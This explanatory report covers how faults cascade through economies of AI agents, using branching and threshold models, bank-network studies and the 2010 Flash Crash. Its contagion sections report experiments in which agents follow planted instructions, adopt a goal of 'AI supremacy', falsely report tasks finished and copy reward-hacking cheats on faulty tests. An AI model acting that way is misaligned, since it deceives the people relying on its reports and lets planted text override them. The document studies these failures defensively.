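# Cascading failures in self-organizing economies of AI agents, and thresholds for human intervention

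## What is a self-organizing economy of AI agents, and how much of one exists?

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking a series of actions, such as searches, messages or purchases, without a person approving each step. Most current agents run on large language models, which are trained on huge amounts of text and can also operate other software. An agent economy is a set of AI agents that exchange goods, services, money or tasks with one another and with people. It is self-organizing when the agents' own choices, rather than anyone's plan, determine partners, prices and the division of labour.

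Human markets are largely self-organizing in this sense, and they sometimes collapse. AI researchers and central banks now study whether markets of agents could also collapse, perhaps too fast for anyone to step in. They also ask whether people should decide beforehand when to slow or stop such a market.

### One holiday, step by step

Suppose a traveller tells a personal agent to book a week by the sea in June for under $1,500. The agent has no list of vacancies, so it pays another company's search agent a few cents to find some. The search agent returns twenty rooms. The personal agent picks one and negotiates with the hotel's sales agent, which asks for $1,400. The personal agent offers to move the arrival to a Tuesday, the two settle on $1,290, and the personal agent pays.

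*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) describes two personal agents that try to book the same accommodation for the same date. Each has information about its user's priorities, which are a nearby beach for one and good public transport for the other. One agent can let the other have the booking in return for a payment, which it can spend later on a request that matters more to its user.

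The traveller sees only the instruction at the start and a result at the end, which depends on how much they have delegated. An agent that only recommends returns a shortlist, and the traveller does the booking. An agent that acts with approval goes as far as the checkout and waits for a yes. An agent that acts alone sends a receipt. Even when the traveller has to approve the booking, they approve only a room and a total price. The hiring of the search agent, the haggling and any deal with the rival have already happened, and the checkout page doesn't have to show them.

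### Planned or accidental, sealed or open

Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind classify agent economies by their origin and their boundary with the human economy. An agent economy is intentional if somebody builds it for a purpose, such as safe experimentation, and emergent if it arises as a side effect of many people adopting agents. Its boundary is permeable to the extent that events in the agent economy affect the human economy and the reverse. A laboratory market that uses play money is intentional and nearly impermeable. Agents that spend their users' dollars in ordinary shops form an emergent and highly permeable economy, which is just the existing economy with agents in it.

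They expect things to end up in that corner by default, with a vast agent economy that arises by accident and is probably permeable. They worry about spillover, where a crisis among agents sets off a crisis among people. Sealing the boundary completely would remove the danger, but it would also make the agents useless for tasks like booking a holiday, which requires a real hotel room. So they consider partial seals, such as a special currency for dealings between agents, which people could exchange for ordinary money only under rules. In the holiday example, the rival's compensation would be paid in that currency and the hotel bill in dollars, so a collapse of the agents' currency would only partly affect the hotel.

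It is unclear who would put up such a boundary. Permeability depends on the choices of many people and firms, and none controls it alone, so changing it requires them to act together. A hotel that turns agents away does little to seal the economy if the hotel next door accepts them.

### Agents that organize themselves by payments

Qi, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Economy of Minds*, tested whether payments alone can organize a group of agents. Their economy is intentional, and it is sealed because the money is just a score inside the program. Every agent runs on the same language model, which the researchers left unchanged. Agents differ in their two written instructions (one for when to wake up, one for what to do), their fixed bid and their wealth. The researchers also kept each agent too limited to do a whole task well. For mathematics problems, they started with planners, executors and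 verifiers whose output limits averaged 128 tokens, roughly a hundred words. For questions about company filings, each agent could use only one of four tools.

A task then runs as a string of auctions. At each step every agent checks the state of the work against its wake-up instruction, and among those that wake the highest bidder acts. It pays its bid to whichever agent acted just before it (the first one pays the house) and collects any reward that the task yields at that step. So the agent that acts at step *t* changes its wealth by

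*r*ₜ − *b*ₜ + *b*ₜ₊₁

where *r*ₜ is the reward, *b*ₜ its own bid and *b*ₜ₊₁ the bid of the agent that acts next, or zero if none does.

In an invented example, a planner bids 3, an executor 5 and a verifier 6, and a correct answer earns 10. The planner gains 5 − 3 = 2, the executor 6 − 5 = 1 and the verifier 10 − 6 = 4. If the answer is wrong and earns nothing, the planner and the executor still gain, but the verifier loses 6. After enough wrong answers, the verifier goes bankrupt. Unless a new agent replaces it, nobody then pays the executor for that kind of work, and the executor takes the loss. This is how agents whose work is useful to later agents get rich without a supervisor grading them.

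Each agent pays rent between tasks. The program deletes agents whose wealth has fallen below zero and replaces them, some with modified versions of the bankrupt agents and others with slightly altered copies of rich ones. The first time a new agent wakes, the program sets its bid just above the highest competing bid, which guarantees it one trial.

The agents developed a working division of labour that nobody had designed, and Qi and colleagues tested it on five kinds of task. On financial questions, the group's score rose from 45% to 60% after thirty training tasks, while a single agent with the full set of tools scored 45% and a group that only debated scored 50%. In a problem about moving data between computers cheaply, the group's average cost was 673, against 930 for a rival method. Its margin over a single agent was smaller in chip design, where it scored 39.3 against 43.1 on a measure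 of energy and delay (lower is better). Scores were very low on open-ended science questions, where the economy averaged 8.5% and a competing system that also improves itself averaged 1.8%.

In mathematics, the headline rise from 15.9% to 57.0% is from the best run. The mean across runs was 43.9%, below the 51.9% officially reported for the same model when it works on whole problems by itself.

By the definition given earlier, this economy is also only partly self-organizing. The auctions determined which agents worked together and in what order, but a formula fixed the bids, and the researchers chose the opening roles, the rent and the rewards. When they raised the rent, or raised or lowered the rewards, the mean mathematics score dropped to between 39.0% and 41.8%. These results also all measure task performance, and an economy can perform well and still be fragile.

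### What exists by December 2026

Agents that can pay are very new outside the laboratory. In *Agents of change*, a speech for the Bank of England on 30 June 2026, Breeden (2026) said that consumers were using agents mainly in "recommendation mode", with people still carrying out the transactions. Ten weeks later, Meta released Muse, a personal agent that books, buys and negotiates for its user (Constantin, 2026, *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent*). Most consumers said at the time that they did not trust AI enough to let it spend their money (Sataua, 2026, *Meta's new AI can shop, choose and check out*).

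Even so, by 21 October more than 10 million users in the US and Canada had set up a Muse agent, and a quarter of them used it daily. Shopping was the most common use, with an average purchase of over $200. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, gave these figures to financial analysts. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse*, adds that first-week purchases exceeded expectations by so much that Meta had to get the payment company Stripe to raise credit limits set in advance.

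OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, offers competing agents called Dots. They have been able to make payments since 13 November, at first only for US subscribers to the Pro plan (*Introducing ChatGPT Wallet*, 2026). On 2 December the company opened Dots to subscribers of the cheaper Plus plan worldwide. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives an example of what they do unasked. An agent notices that a television its user bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less, and it checks the store's price-match policy. It starts the refund request only after the user approves.

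Both products need the user's approval before they buy anything. Muse can keep comparing goods after the user closes the app, but each purchase needs separate approval, even if the user has already connected the shop and saved a card, according to GeekRadar's *Meta launches Muse in the UK* (2026). With OpenAI's wallet, the user reviews the items and the total, picks the card and confirms with a face or fingerprint scan, according to Steele's *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (2026). Steele notes that OpenAI expects users to delegate more over time, while some retailers ban agents from their platforms.

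A practical reason to keep the approval for now is that agents still fail often. In a test built on more than ten million real interactions, the most advanced agents failed at over a third of everyday tasks, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI向全球ChatGPT Plus用户推送智能体Dots，支持自动盯降价与授权付款* (2026), a Chinese news report on the December release.

These agents act for buyers, and they mostly still use websites built for people. Agents like the search agent and the hotel's sales agent in the holiday example are largely missing. To help fill this gap, Meta is working with Shopify and Walmart on a standard, the Personal Agent Protocol, that would let consumers' agents deal directly with businesses' agents. Osmonbekov reported that Meta's finance chief, Susan Li, told analysts adoption "will likely be uneven" because businesses are wary of giving up their customer relationships.

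The data for finance are better. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a joint survey with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), a UK regulator, drew responses from 196 firms, 105 of which answered the detailed questions about agents. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reported that about 80% of the 105 had deployed agents and a further 14% planned to within a year. A firm could report several kinds of use, so the shares below add up to more than 100%.

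| Degree of autonomy | What people do | Share of the 105 firms |
|---|---|---|
| Recommending | Make the decision themselves | 80% |
| Acting with approval | Approve certain actions | 22% |
| Acting alone within set rules | Write the rules beforehand | 46% |
| Acting alone with broad autonomy | Little, in real time | 2% |

Two per cent of the 105 firms surveyed is about two firms. No more than 9% expected to let agents execute trades, start payments or approve outcomes for customers, even counting plans for the coming year. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI make trading decisions on its own, according to 凤凰网财经's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese summary of *Financial Times* reporting. The survey is small and relies on self-reporting, but a global survey also suggests limited use. More than half of financial firms are experimenting with agents, and around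 21% have moved past the pilot stage. Burges Salmon's *An eye on AI in financial services*, a law firm's summary, suggests that the 21% are mostly young technology companies.

There are a great many AI agents, but not yet much of an agent economy. That could change quickly. In its *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, a letter to a parliamentary committee, the Bank of England says risks to the financial system are likely to increase, "potentially rapidly", as firms deploy more advanced AI.

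### How an economy can fail when every agent does its job

An agent economy can be unsafe even if each agent in it is safe. Suppose the seaside town has 1,000 rooms and 600 travellers, each with an agent told to secure a good room and keep options open. Cancellation is free, so each agent tries to reserve two rooms. The first 500 agents take every room in town. The last 100 find nothing, and their users holiday elsewhere. A week before arrival, the 500 agents each release the room they do not need, leaving the hotels with 500 empty rooms, 100 of which would otherwise have had guests.

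Every agent worked correctly and obeyed its user, but each could hold a second room for free even though this left fewer rooms for other people. Economists call such an unpriced effect on others an externality. If one agent had declined to hold a second room, its user would have lost flexibility and the town would have been almost as full. Asking travellers to approve bookings at the checkout would not have helped much either, because each would have found a refundable booking sensible and approved it. A deposit on the second room would have helped, because the agent would then have had to weigh the cost.

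Now suppose the hotels had hired staff and ordered supplies because they were fully booked. A hotel that ends up half empty cannot pay its laundry, which then cannot pay its drivers. A cascade is a failure like this, in which each part that fails makes further parts more likely to fail. Systemic risk is the risk that a whole system stops working, as distinct from the failure of single members. One hotel's bankruptcy is not a systemic failure, but it would be one if nobody in the town could book, staff or supply a room. *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (Business Quarter, 2026) reports that the Bank of England raised a systemic concern in November 2026, warning that increasingly autonomous AI could amplify swings in financial markets, and that its Financial Policy Committee looked at what happens when many agents respond to similar information.

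An intervention threshold is a condition set in advance that, once met, slows or halts agent activity or passes decisions to people. The town might rule that when agents hold more than 700 rooms on refundable terms, every further booking by an agent must go through a human clerk. Breeden asked whether agents in financial markets need something similar to the circuit breakers that halt trading automatically. Any such threshold requires someone to measure the total, but in the town each hotel and each agent has a record of only its own bookings. Tomašev and colleagues point out that when many users and organizations control the agents, there may be no single party that can observe the whole system.

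## How can a fault pass from one agent to the next?

Contagion is the spread of a fault from one agent to another through a direct link. In the seaside town, the laundry failed because the half-empty hotel didn't pay its bill, and the drivers failed because the laundry didn't pay them. The fault can be a shortage of money, a false belief, a harmful instruction or a bad habit. Agents can also fail together without any link, because they react to the same price or run on the same model, but that is a different mechanism with different remedies.

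### Five kinds of link

The simplest way for a fault to pass between agents is in a message. An agent that runs on a language model receives both information and instructions as text, and does not reliably tell them apart. A sales agent that quotes the wrong cancellation policy misleads every agent that asks, and a manipulative message can change what the agent reading it does next. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) reviewed 15 published designs for AI trading agents and found that 10 pass free text from one agent to another.

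Agents can also spread goals through messages. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) gave one of six agents on a software project a cause to promote, such as the protection of whales or the supremacy of AI over people. That agent could only send direct messages. They counted another agent as converted if its memory file ended up advocating the cause. Agents running on three of the six models tested were converted to AI supremacy, and harmless causes generally spread more easily. When the first agent could reach the others only through a go-between, the cause usually spread no further than the go-between. A brief warning in the agents' instructions stopped nearly all the spread.

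A fault can persist in shared memory. One agent saves a mistake to a file, and another agent (or the same one a week later) reads it as established fact. Wang and Saxena audited the seven designs that had released their code and found that four reuse stored notes without checking their contents. People can also pass a fault between agents. Lawyers have copied cases that a chatbot invented into court filings, where other people's software can pick them up.

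Delegation can pass a fault in either direction, because the hiring agent can send a wrong instruction and the hired agent can return a false result. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes two weeks in which twenty AI researchers worked with, and tried to break, agents that had their own email accounts and file systems. In several cases, an agent reported a task as finished when the state of the computer showed otherwise. If the hotel's sales agent falsely reported a booking as finished, the traveller's agent would go on to buy train tickets even though no room was booked.

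A faulty agent may also attract more work than a sound one. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, found that reward hacking (earning a passing score by exploiting flaws in how the work is graded) can steer tasks towards the agents that do it. When agents belong to different firms, nobody may be able to correct this. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a framework written for the Australian government, warn of failures between agents "that no single organisation's controls can reach". The traveller can stop using a search agent but cannot inspect the agents it hires.

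An unpaid debt can spread harm without any false information. The laundry can run out of money even if its software works perfectly. Wang and Saxena similarly distinguish infection, which corrupts each receiver in turn, from harm that spreads through agents that behave correctly. Software that looks for corrupted agents can detect only infection.

The last way a fault can pass between agents is imitation. An agent sees that a shortcut worked for another agent and takes it too, though no one asked it to.

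### When does a fault keep spreading?

The simplest account of contagion is a branching model, which epidemiologists also use for disease. Suppose a faulty agent has 10 contacts and passes the fault to each with a probability of 8%. On average it passes the fault to 10 × 0.08 = 0.8 agents. This average is the reproduction number, *R*. Those 0.8 agents pass the fault to 0.64 more, and so on, so the average outbreak, counting the first agent, comes to

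1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.512 + … = 1 / (1 − 0.8) = 5 agents.

Individual outbreaks vary a lot around that average. In 43% of cases the first agent infects nobody.

If the probability is 12% instead, *R* is 1.2 and each generation is on average larger than the one before. Many outbreaks still die early by luck. Let *s* be the chance that an outbreak grows large. It fails to do so only if none of the agents that the first one infects starts a lasting outbreak of its own. If the number of agents that each one infects varies at random around 1.2 (a Poisson distribution, in the usual version), this gives

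*s* = 1 − e^(−1.2*s*)

which has the solution *s* ≈ 0.31. So about 31% of outbreaks grow large. If every agent has exactly ten contacts, the figure is 34%.

A fairly small change in each agent, from 8% to 12%, thus takes the system from a state where every outbreak stays small to one where nearly a third grow large. The change would also be easy to miss, because at *R* = 1.2 there is a 15% chance that five outbreaks in a row all die out, and someone who had watched them could reasonably think the system safe.

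Wang and Saxena apply this model to language-model agents, with *k* as the number of agents that read each message and *p* as the probability that a reader both obeys a harmful message and passes it on. They take *p* from published tests of how often agents follow instructions that an outsider has planted in what they read. The most resistant model in one such test, Claude Opus 4.6, followed them 10.7% of the time. With ten readers per message, *R* is 1.07 and one corrupted agent has a 14% chance of starting an outbreak that never dies out. With twenty readers, the chance is 85%. Gemini 3.1 Pro followed the planted instructions 29.6% of the time, so four readers are enough to push *R* above one.

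Only the product of *k* and *p* matters, so making agents ten times harder to fool achieves nothing if each message also reaches ten times as many agents. This is a problem for any forum where all agents read all posts, because *k* then grows with the population.

The weak point is *p*, because the tests measured only whether an agent obeyed a planted instruction, while the model also requires the agent to pass it on. Wang and Saxena accept this and treat the rates as upper limits. If half of the agents that obey also pass the message on, 10.7% becomes 5.35% and an outbreak needs 19 readers per message instead of ten. Papadopoulos and colleagues' causes did not easily get past a go-between, which suggests that passing things on is the harder part. The rates also come from deliberate attacks, so they are a poor guide to how far an honest mistake about a hotel's prices would spread.

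The model also assumes that each contact has an independent chance of passing on the fault and that no agent receives the same fault from two others. Wang and Saxena say it therefore describes only the early phase of an outbreak. For debts, the independence assumption is wrong from the start, because whether one more unpaid bill ruins a firm depends on how many it already has.

### When one failure is not enough

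*A simple model of global cascades on random networks* (Watts, 2002) replaces the independent chances with a threshold. An agent fails once a given share of its neighbours (the agents directly linked to it) has failed. Watts had fads and new technologies in mind as well as breakdowns, but the rule suits debts particularly well.

A network of six agents is small enough to work through by hand. Each agent has $45 in reserve, and other agents owe it a total of $100, split equally among them. An agent that fails repays nothing, and an agent whose losses exceed its reserve also fails. The table shows how many agents fail in total, including those that failed first.

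| Who owes whom | Each debt | One fails first | Two fail first | Three fail first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three separate pairs, each agent owing its partner | $100 | 2 | 2 or 4 | 4 or 6 |
| A circle, each agent owing the next one | $100 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| A circle, each agent owing the next three | $33 | 1 | 2 or 6 | 6 |
| Every agent owing all the others | $20 | 1 | 2 | 6 |

In the circle of six agents, A to F, each agent owes the next three. If A fails, B, C and D lose $33 each and survive. If A and B fail together, C and D lose $67 each and fail, which makes E and F fail too. If A and D fail together, the four survivors lose only $33 each and none of them fails, so someone who had seen only this case would badly underestimate how far failures can spread. Of the fifteen possible pairs, twelve make every other agent fail and three make no others fail.

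More lending reduces the average number of failures but raises the chance that all the agents fail. Suppose each of six agents has a 5% chance of failing by itself in a given year, independently. If they switch from lending in separate pairs to lending to everybody, the average number of failures falls from 0.59 to 0.31 a year, while the chance that all six fail rises from 0.09% to 0.22%.

Watts found the same tension in large random networks. Call an agent vulnerable if the failure of a single neighbour is enough to bring it down. With a threshold of 18%, an agent is vulnerable if it has five neighbours or fewer, since one in five is 20% and one in six is under 17%. A small shock can set off a very large cascade only if the vulnerable agents connect to one another across the network. Watts's condition for this amounts to another reproduction number, which counts only vulnerable agents:

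*R* = Σ *k*(*k* − 1) *ρ*ₖ *p*ₖ / *z*

Here *p*ₖ is the share of agents with *k* neighbours, *ρ*ₖ is the chance that such an agent is vulnerable, and *z* is the average number of neighbours. The factor *k* − 1 appears because a failure that arrives along one link can spread only along the others.

For a threshold of 18%, *R* is about 1.9 when agents have three neighbours on average, and it drops below one at about 5.8. Additional links give a failure more routes at first, but eventually most agents have so many neighbours that the failure of one is not enough to bring them down. Watts ran 1,000 trials near this upper limit, on networks of 1,000 agents with an average of 6.14 neighbours (small networks remain exposed slightly past the theoretical limit). In one trial the shock brought down the whole network, and in the others it died out, although the shock that spread had not looked unusual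 beforehand. Once a cascade has taken all the vulnerable agents, the sturdier ones have several failed neighbours at once and fail as well.

Threshold failures differ most from disease in how extra links affect their spread. Extra links always help an infection, but past a certain point they obstruct a threshold failure. *Epidemic processes in complex networks* (2014), a review, compares the two for networks in which everyone has about the same number of links. With ten links each, an infection spreads widely if its strength per link is above roughly one in ten, while a threshold failure spreads widely if the threshold is below one in ten.

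In *Contagion in financial networks* (2010), Gai and Kapadia used the same mathematics to study banks and concluded that financial systems are "robust-yet-fragile". For the paper's March 2008 draft, they simulated 1,000 banks, each of which had lent a fifth of its assets to other banks in equal parts and could absorb losses of 4% of its assets. A bank therefore needed at least five borrowers to survive the default of one, because with four it would lose 5% of its assets. They then wiped out the outside assets of one bank at random, repeated this 1,000 times for each density of links, and counted the runs in which more than 5% of banks failed.

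About 80% of the runs ended that way when banks had three or four links each on average. When they had more than eight, at most five runs in 1,000 did, but every bank failed in those runs. Smaller reserves made contagion more likely and possible over a wider range of link densities. Letting creditors recover part of their money made contagion less likely without changing the overall pattern.

Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Tahbaz-Salehi (2011) found a related reversal in financial networks. Spreading debts more evenly makes a network more stable as long as shocks are few and small, but beyond a certain point the same dense links spread the damage.

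Gai and Kapadia's percentages all assume that a first failure has already happened, which makes contagion look more common than it is. *How likely is contagion in financial networks?* proposes a stricter test, which counts contagion as weak if a group of firms is no more likely to default through its debtors than through separate shocks that hit each firm directly. A network could produce large simulated collapses and still have weak contagion by this test.

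It isn't clear where agents would fall on this scale. An agent can deal with far more partners than a purchasing department could, which suggests dense networks and rare but total collapses. But the traveller's agent paid for the room straight away, and agents that pay at once build up few debts. Gai and Kapadia also assume that a crisis moves too fast for banks to change whom they lend to, whereas software could cut off a struggling partner within seconds. Doing so would protect the agent but might cause the partner to fail.

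### Copying a shortcut that worked

The best experimental evidence of contagion between agents concerns imitation. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with six commercial models and 20,111 agents, and preregistered the design and predictions of each. The agents had to solve programming problems that included a faulty test, which every correct solution failed. Vaid instructed them not to rig their code to pass, and to stop and report the problem if they could not complete the task. An agent that rigged its code anyway counted as cheating.

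Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. Agents in teams could open a shared record of their teammates' submissions. Of those that saw a cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. But a third of the agents in teams cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty and they had no example to copy. Vaid traced this to one sentence in their instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted.

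Most of the effect came from the first example. With one of the models, gpt-5.6-terra, 17% of agents cheated when the record showed no accepted cheat, 58% when it showed one and 68% when it showed three. Nearly all the susceptible agents were what Watts calls vulnerable, meaning that a single neighbour was enough to tip them. Imitation therefore seems to spread more like an infection than like a chain of bad debts, and extra links would offer little protection against it.

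Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours, with no label showing whether it had been accepted. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents always submitted honest work. On the first problem, when the honest agents kept quiet, the share of agents cheating rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

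Multiplying six neighbours by 44% gives a reproduction number of 2.6, which is too high because it counts an agent with several cheating neighbours once for each of them. Cheating in fact grew much more slowly. Imitation was also not the only influence. In a separate experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail, although no one had shown them a cheat. On the second problem in the networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so how readily a fault spreads through the same network appears to depend on the task.

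Whether a fault spreads also depends on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. This may not hold elsewhere, since Vaid notes that Hu and colleagues found that an earlier Claude model copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did. A market that mixes models would presumably contain some agents that stop a fault and others that pass it on.

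Catching a cheat did not always stop other agents from cheating. When an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, 34% of the agents that then saw them cheated anyway. Adding a note to the record that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%. Warnings from honest agents worked better, but only if they came before the record marked the cheat as accepted. After a warning, 20% of agents copied a cheat that had no label, while 82% copied one already marked as accepted. In the networks, warnings kept cheating to 12% after three rounds, compared with 30% without them.

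The habit also persisted when agents moved to a new problem. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on the new problem 70% of the time, even with an empty record in front of them, compared with 32% for agents that had not seen one. At least in this setting, the habit passed only weakly through notes. When a new agent tackled the second problem and knew of the first only through its predecessor's notes, the rate was 39%, compared with 32%.

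These experiments establish that seeing one agent's cheat can cause another to cheat, whereas most evidence about multi-agent systems can't establish causation. They are much weaker evidence of how far cheating would spread in an economy. Every task was a programming problem that no agent could pass honestly, so the temptation to cheat was as strong as possible. The agents faced no penalty for cheating, and there were no customers to complain or take their business elsewhere.

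Money could help a fault spread or help stop it. A shop that loses money to a trick has a reason to find it and refuse to pay, but when a trick does get paid, the payment is a stronger incentive than a label in a file. In Qi and colleagues' artificial economy, the program replaced some bankrupt agents with altered copies of rich ones, so a profitable fault would have spread even if no agent looked at another's work. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and it is still unknown how often one arises among agents already in use.

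## How can agents that never communicate fail together?

The agents that copied cheats in Vaid's experiments had seen one another's work, but agents can also fail together with no contact at all. Suppose every traveller's agent in the seaside town watches room prices and rebooks whenever it finds a room 5% cheaper. One hotel cuts its price, and a few hundred agents cancel elsewhere to book there. The other hotels' pricing software responds by cutting prices too, which sets off more cancellations. The agents haven't sent one another any messages, and there is no faulty agent to switch off.

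This is a correlated response, in which many agents act alike because they share a model, data or a signal. Here the shared signal is a price, and the agents' reactions move it, which triggers more reactions.

### How selling feeds on itself

Suppose bad news lowers a share's price by 2%, and some of its owners use software that sells when the price falls. Their sales lower the price further, which triggers more sales. The feedback gain is the further price fall caused by the selling that a fall of one unit sets off. If the gain is 0.5, the first 2% leads to another 1%, then another 0.5%, and so on:

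2% + 1% + 0.5% + … = 2% / (1 − 0.5) = 4%

With a gain of 0.9, the same news lowers the price by 20%. The total fall comes from the same sum as the average size of an outbreak, with the gain in place of *R*, and it is just as sensitive near one. Raising the gain from 0.5 to 0.6 adds one percentage point to the total fall, while going from 0.8 to 0.9 adds ten. At a gain of one or more, the sum has no limit, and the price keeps falling until other buyers step in or someone halts trading.

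*Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026), a simulation study of wealth management by AI agents, gives a formula for the gain. In simplified form, the gain is the share of the market that the rule-following agents own, times the percentage of their holdings they sell for each 1% fall in price, times the percentage by which the price drops for each 1% of the market sold. In an invented example, the agents own 10% of the market, sell 2.5% of their holdings for each 1% fall, and lower the price by 2% for each 1% of the market they sell. The gain is 0.10 × 2.5 × 2 = 0.5. If more people adopt the same agent and its share of the market grows to 18%, the gain rises to 0.9, and at 20% it reaches one, even though the agent itself has not changed. Its maker could test it thoroughly and still not know how close the gain was to one, because that depends on how many other people use similar agents.

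The formula assumes that the price drops in proportion to sales. In real markets the drop tends to grow with roughly the square root of sales, so selling four times as much only doubles the drop. The gain therefore shrinks as selling continues, and most loops stop on their own. But the gain also rises with volatility (the size of a price's usual swings), so a gain measured in a calm month underestimates the gain in a panic.

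Owners with debts can get caught in such a loop even without a selling rule. Suppose a trader owns $100 of shares, bought with $20 of their own money and an $80 loan, and the lender allows at most $5 of shares for each $1 of the trader's own money. If the price falls by 2%, the shares are worth $98 and the trader's own stake is $18. The limit is now 5 × $18 = $90, so the trader has to sell $8 of shares at once. A forced sale like this, at a lower price than a patient seller would get, is called a fire sale, and it pushes other borrowers over their limits.

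Brunnermeier and Pedersen, in *Market Liquidity and Funding Liquidity* (2009), called this a loss spiral and described a second spiral that makes it worse. When prices swing, lenders become more cautious. If this lender reduces the limit from five dollars to four, the trader may hold only $72 of shares and has to sell $26 instead of $8. Shares become harder to sell just as borrowing becomes harder, and each problem worsens the other.

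These loops are much older than AI agents. Kohli recalls that in October 1987 US investors had $60–90 billion in portfolio insurance, a formula for selling shares as prices fell, to limit losses. The formula made sense for each investor, but they all sold during the same crash. In August 2007, funds that chose shares by mathematical models held similar ones and had to sell them at the same time.

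### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

The fastest well-documented case happened in US markets one afternoon in 2010. Staff of two regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), reconstructed it in the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*. Investors were already nervous about Greek debt, and the main share indices had fallen more than 4% since the day before.

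At 2:32 p.m. New York time, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect its shareholdings against a further fall. An E-mini is a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. The company used an algorithm set to target sales equal to 9% of the volume traded over the previous minute, regardless of price or time.

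That rule treats heavy trading as a sign that there are plenty of buyers, which is usually true. But the first buyers that afternoon included high-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and resell within seconds and avoid holding much. They soon resold, largely to one another. By the regulators' count, they traded more than 27,000 contracts in one 14-second stretch while adding only about 200 to their combined holdings. This reselling counted as volume, and CNNMoney (2010) reported that the algorithm responded to the higher volume by sending more sell orders.

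Few of the buyers intended to keep what they bought. Between 2:32 and 2:45, investors who wanted to get out sold about 80,000 contracts net, while investors who wanted to hold bought about 50,000, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. That left 30,000 contracts for other traders to buy. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, used the record of every E-mini trade that week and found that the high-frequency traders and slower market makers together never held more than 6,000. Other firms bought the cheap futures and sold the matching shares, which carried the fall from the futures market into the stock market.

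The SEC's chair, Schapiro (2010), told the Senate that the Dow Jones index dropped 573 points, or 5.49%, in the five minutes after 2:42. By 2:45:28 buyers' outstanding orders for E-minis covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day. At that moment a safeguard in the exchange's software stopped E-mini trading for five seconds. Traders could still place, change and cancel orders, but the exchange matched none of them until it reopened with an auction, as it does each morning. The price steadied and soon began to rise.

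The big seller sold about 35,000 contracts before the pause and finished selling all 75,000 within 20 minutes of starting, according to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*. So it sold more than half of its contracts after the pause, while the market was recovering. The amount of selling therefore can't be the whole explanation for the fall, and the difference after the pause was that buyers had returned.

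Many individual shares saw their worst disruption after the index had started to rise. Small investors had left standing orders to sell if a price fell to a certain level, and the falling prices triggered these orders when hardly anyone was buying. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at least 60% away from their 2:40 prices. By 3:08 most prices were back to normal.

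Experts still disagree about the cause of the crash, and Kirilenko and colleagues list several rival accounts. The regulators' report starts with the big sell order, but Chilton (2010), a CFTC commissioner, concluded in *Crash Cart* that there was "no one culprit". The data firm Nanex argued that the fund's algorithm never sent orders that had to trade at once at whatever price was on offer. Menkveld and Yueshen found that half of its orders were of this kind, but they suspect that the usual link between the prices of futures and shares broke down. Easley and colleagues found abnormal patterns in order flow hours before the crash. In 2015 US prosecutors also accused Navinder Sarao, a trader near London, of contributing to the crash with large sell orders that he intended to cancel. He pleaded guilty to fraud and to placing fake orders, but his plea did not settle how much of the fall those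 orders caused.

The high-frequency traders' role is clearer. In a 2011 draft, Kirilenko, Samadi and colleagues concluded that these traders had not triggered the crash but had made it worse. The final version adds that on 6 May their trading followed prices second by second in the same way as on the previous three days. Tests of their programs on ordinary days would have revealed nothing unusual, because the programs behaved the same way during the crash. The traders also did not know whom they were trading with, since the exchange does not reveal who places an order.

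Those programs followed fixed rules, and it is hard to know whether agents that run on language models would do better. An agent that reads the news might see that nothing had happened to justify the fall and buy, or it might treat the fall itself as bad news and sell.

### Why 10,000 agents can be worth five

A market price can be more accurate than the people who set it because their errors partly cancel out. If 10,000 agents value a share and each is typically wrong by $10, independently of the others, their average is typically wrong by only 10 cents. Averaging helps less in a monoculture, where many agents rely on one or a few underlying models and tend to be wrong in the same direction.

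Let *N* be the number of agents and *ρ* the correlation between any two agents' errors, which is zero if they are unrelated and one if they are identical. The error of the average, as a share of one agent's error, is then

√(*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*)/*N*)

If 10,000 agents are each typically off by $10 and their errors are uncorrelated, their average is typically off by √(1/10,000), or 1%, of that amount, which is 10 cents. If their errors have a correlation of 0.2, the figure is √0.20008, or 45%, which is about $4.50. Adding more agents barely helps, since a million would still leave 45%. An average of just five agents with uncorrelated errors would be about as accurate.

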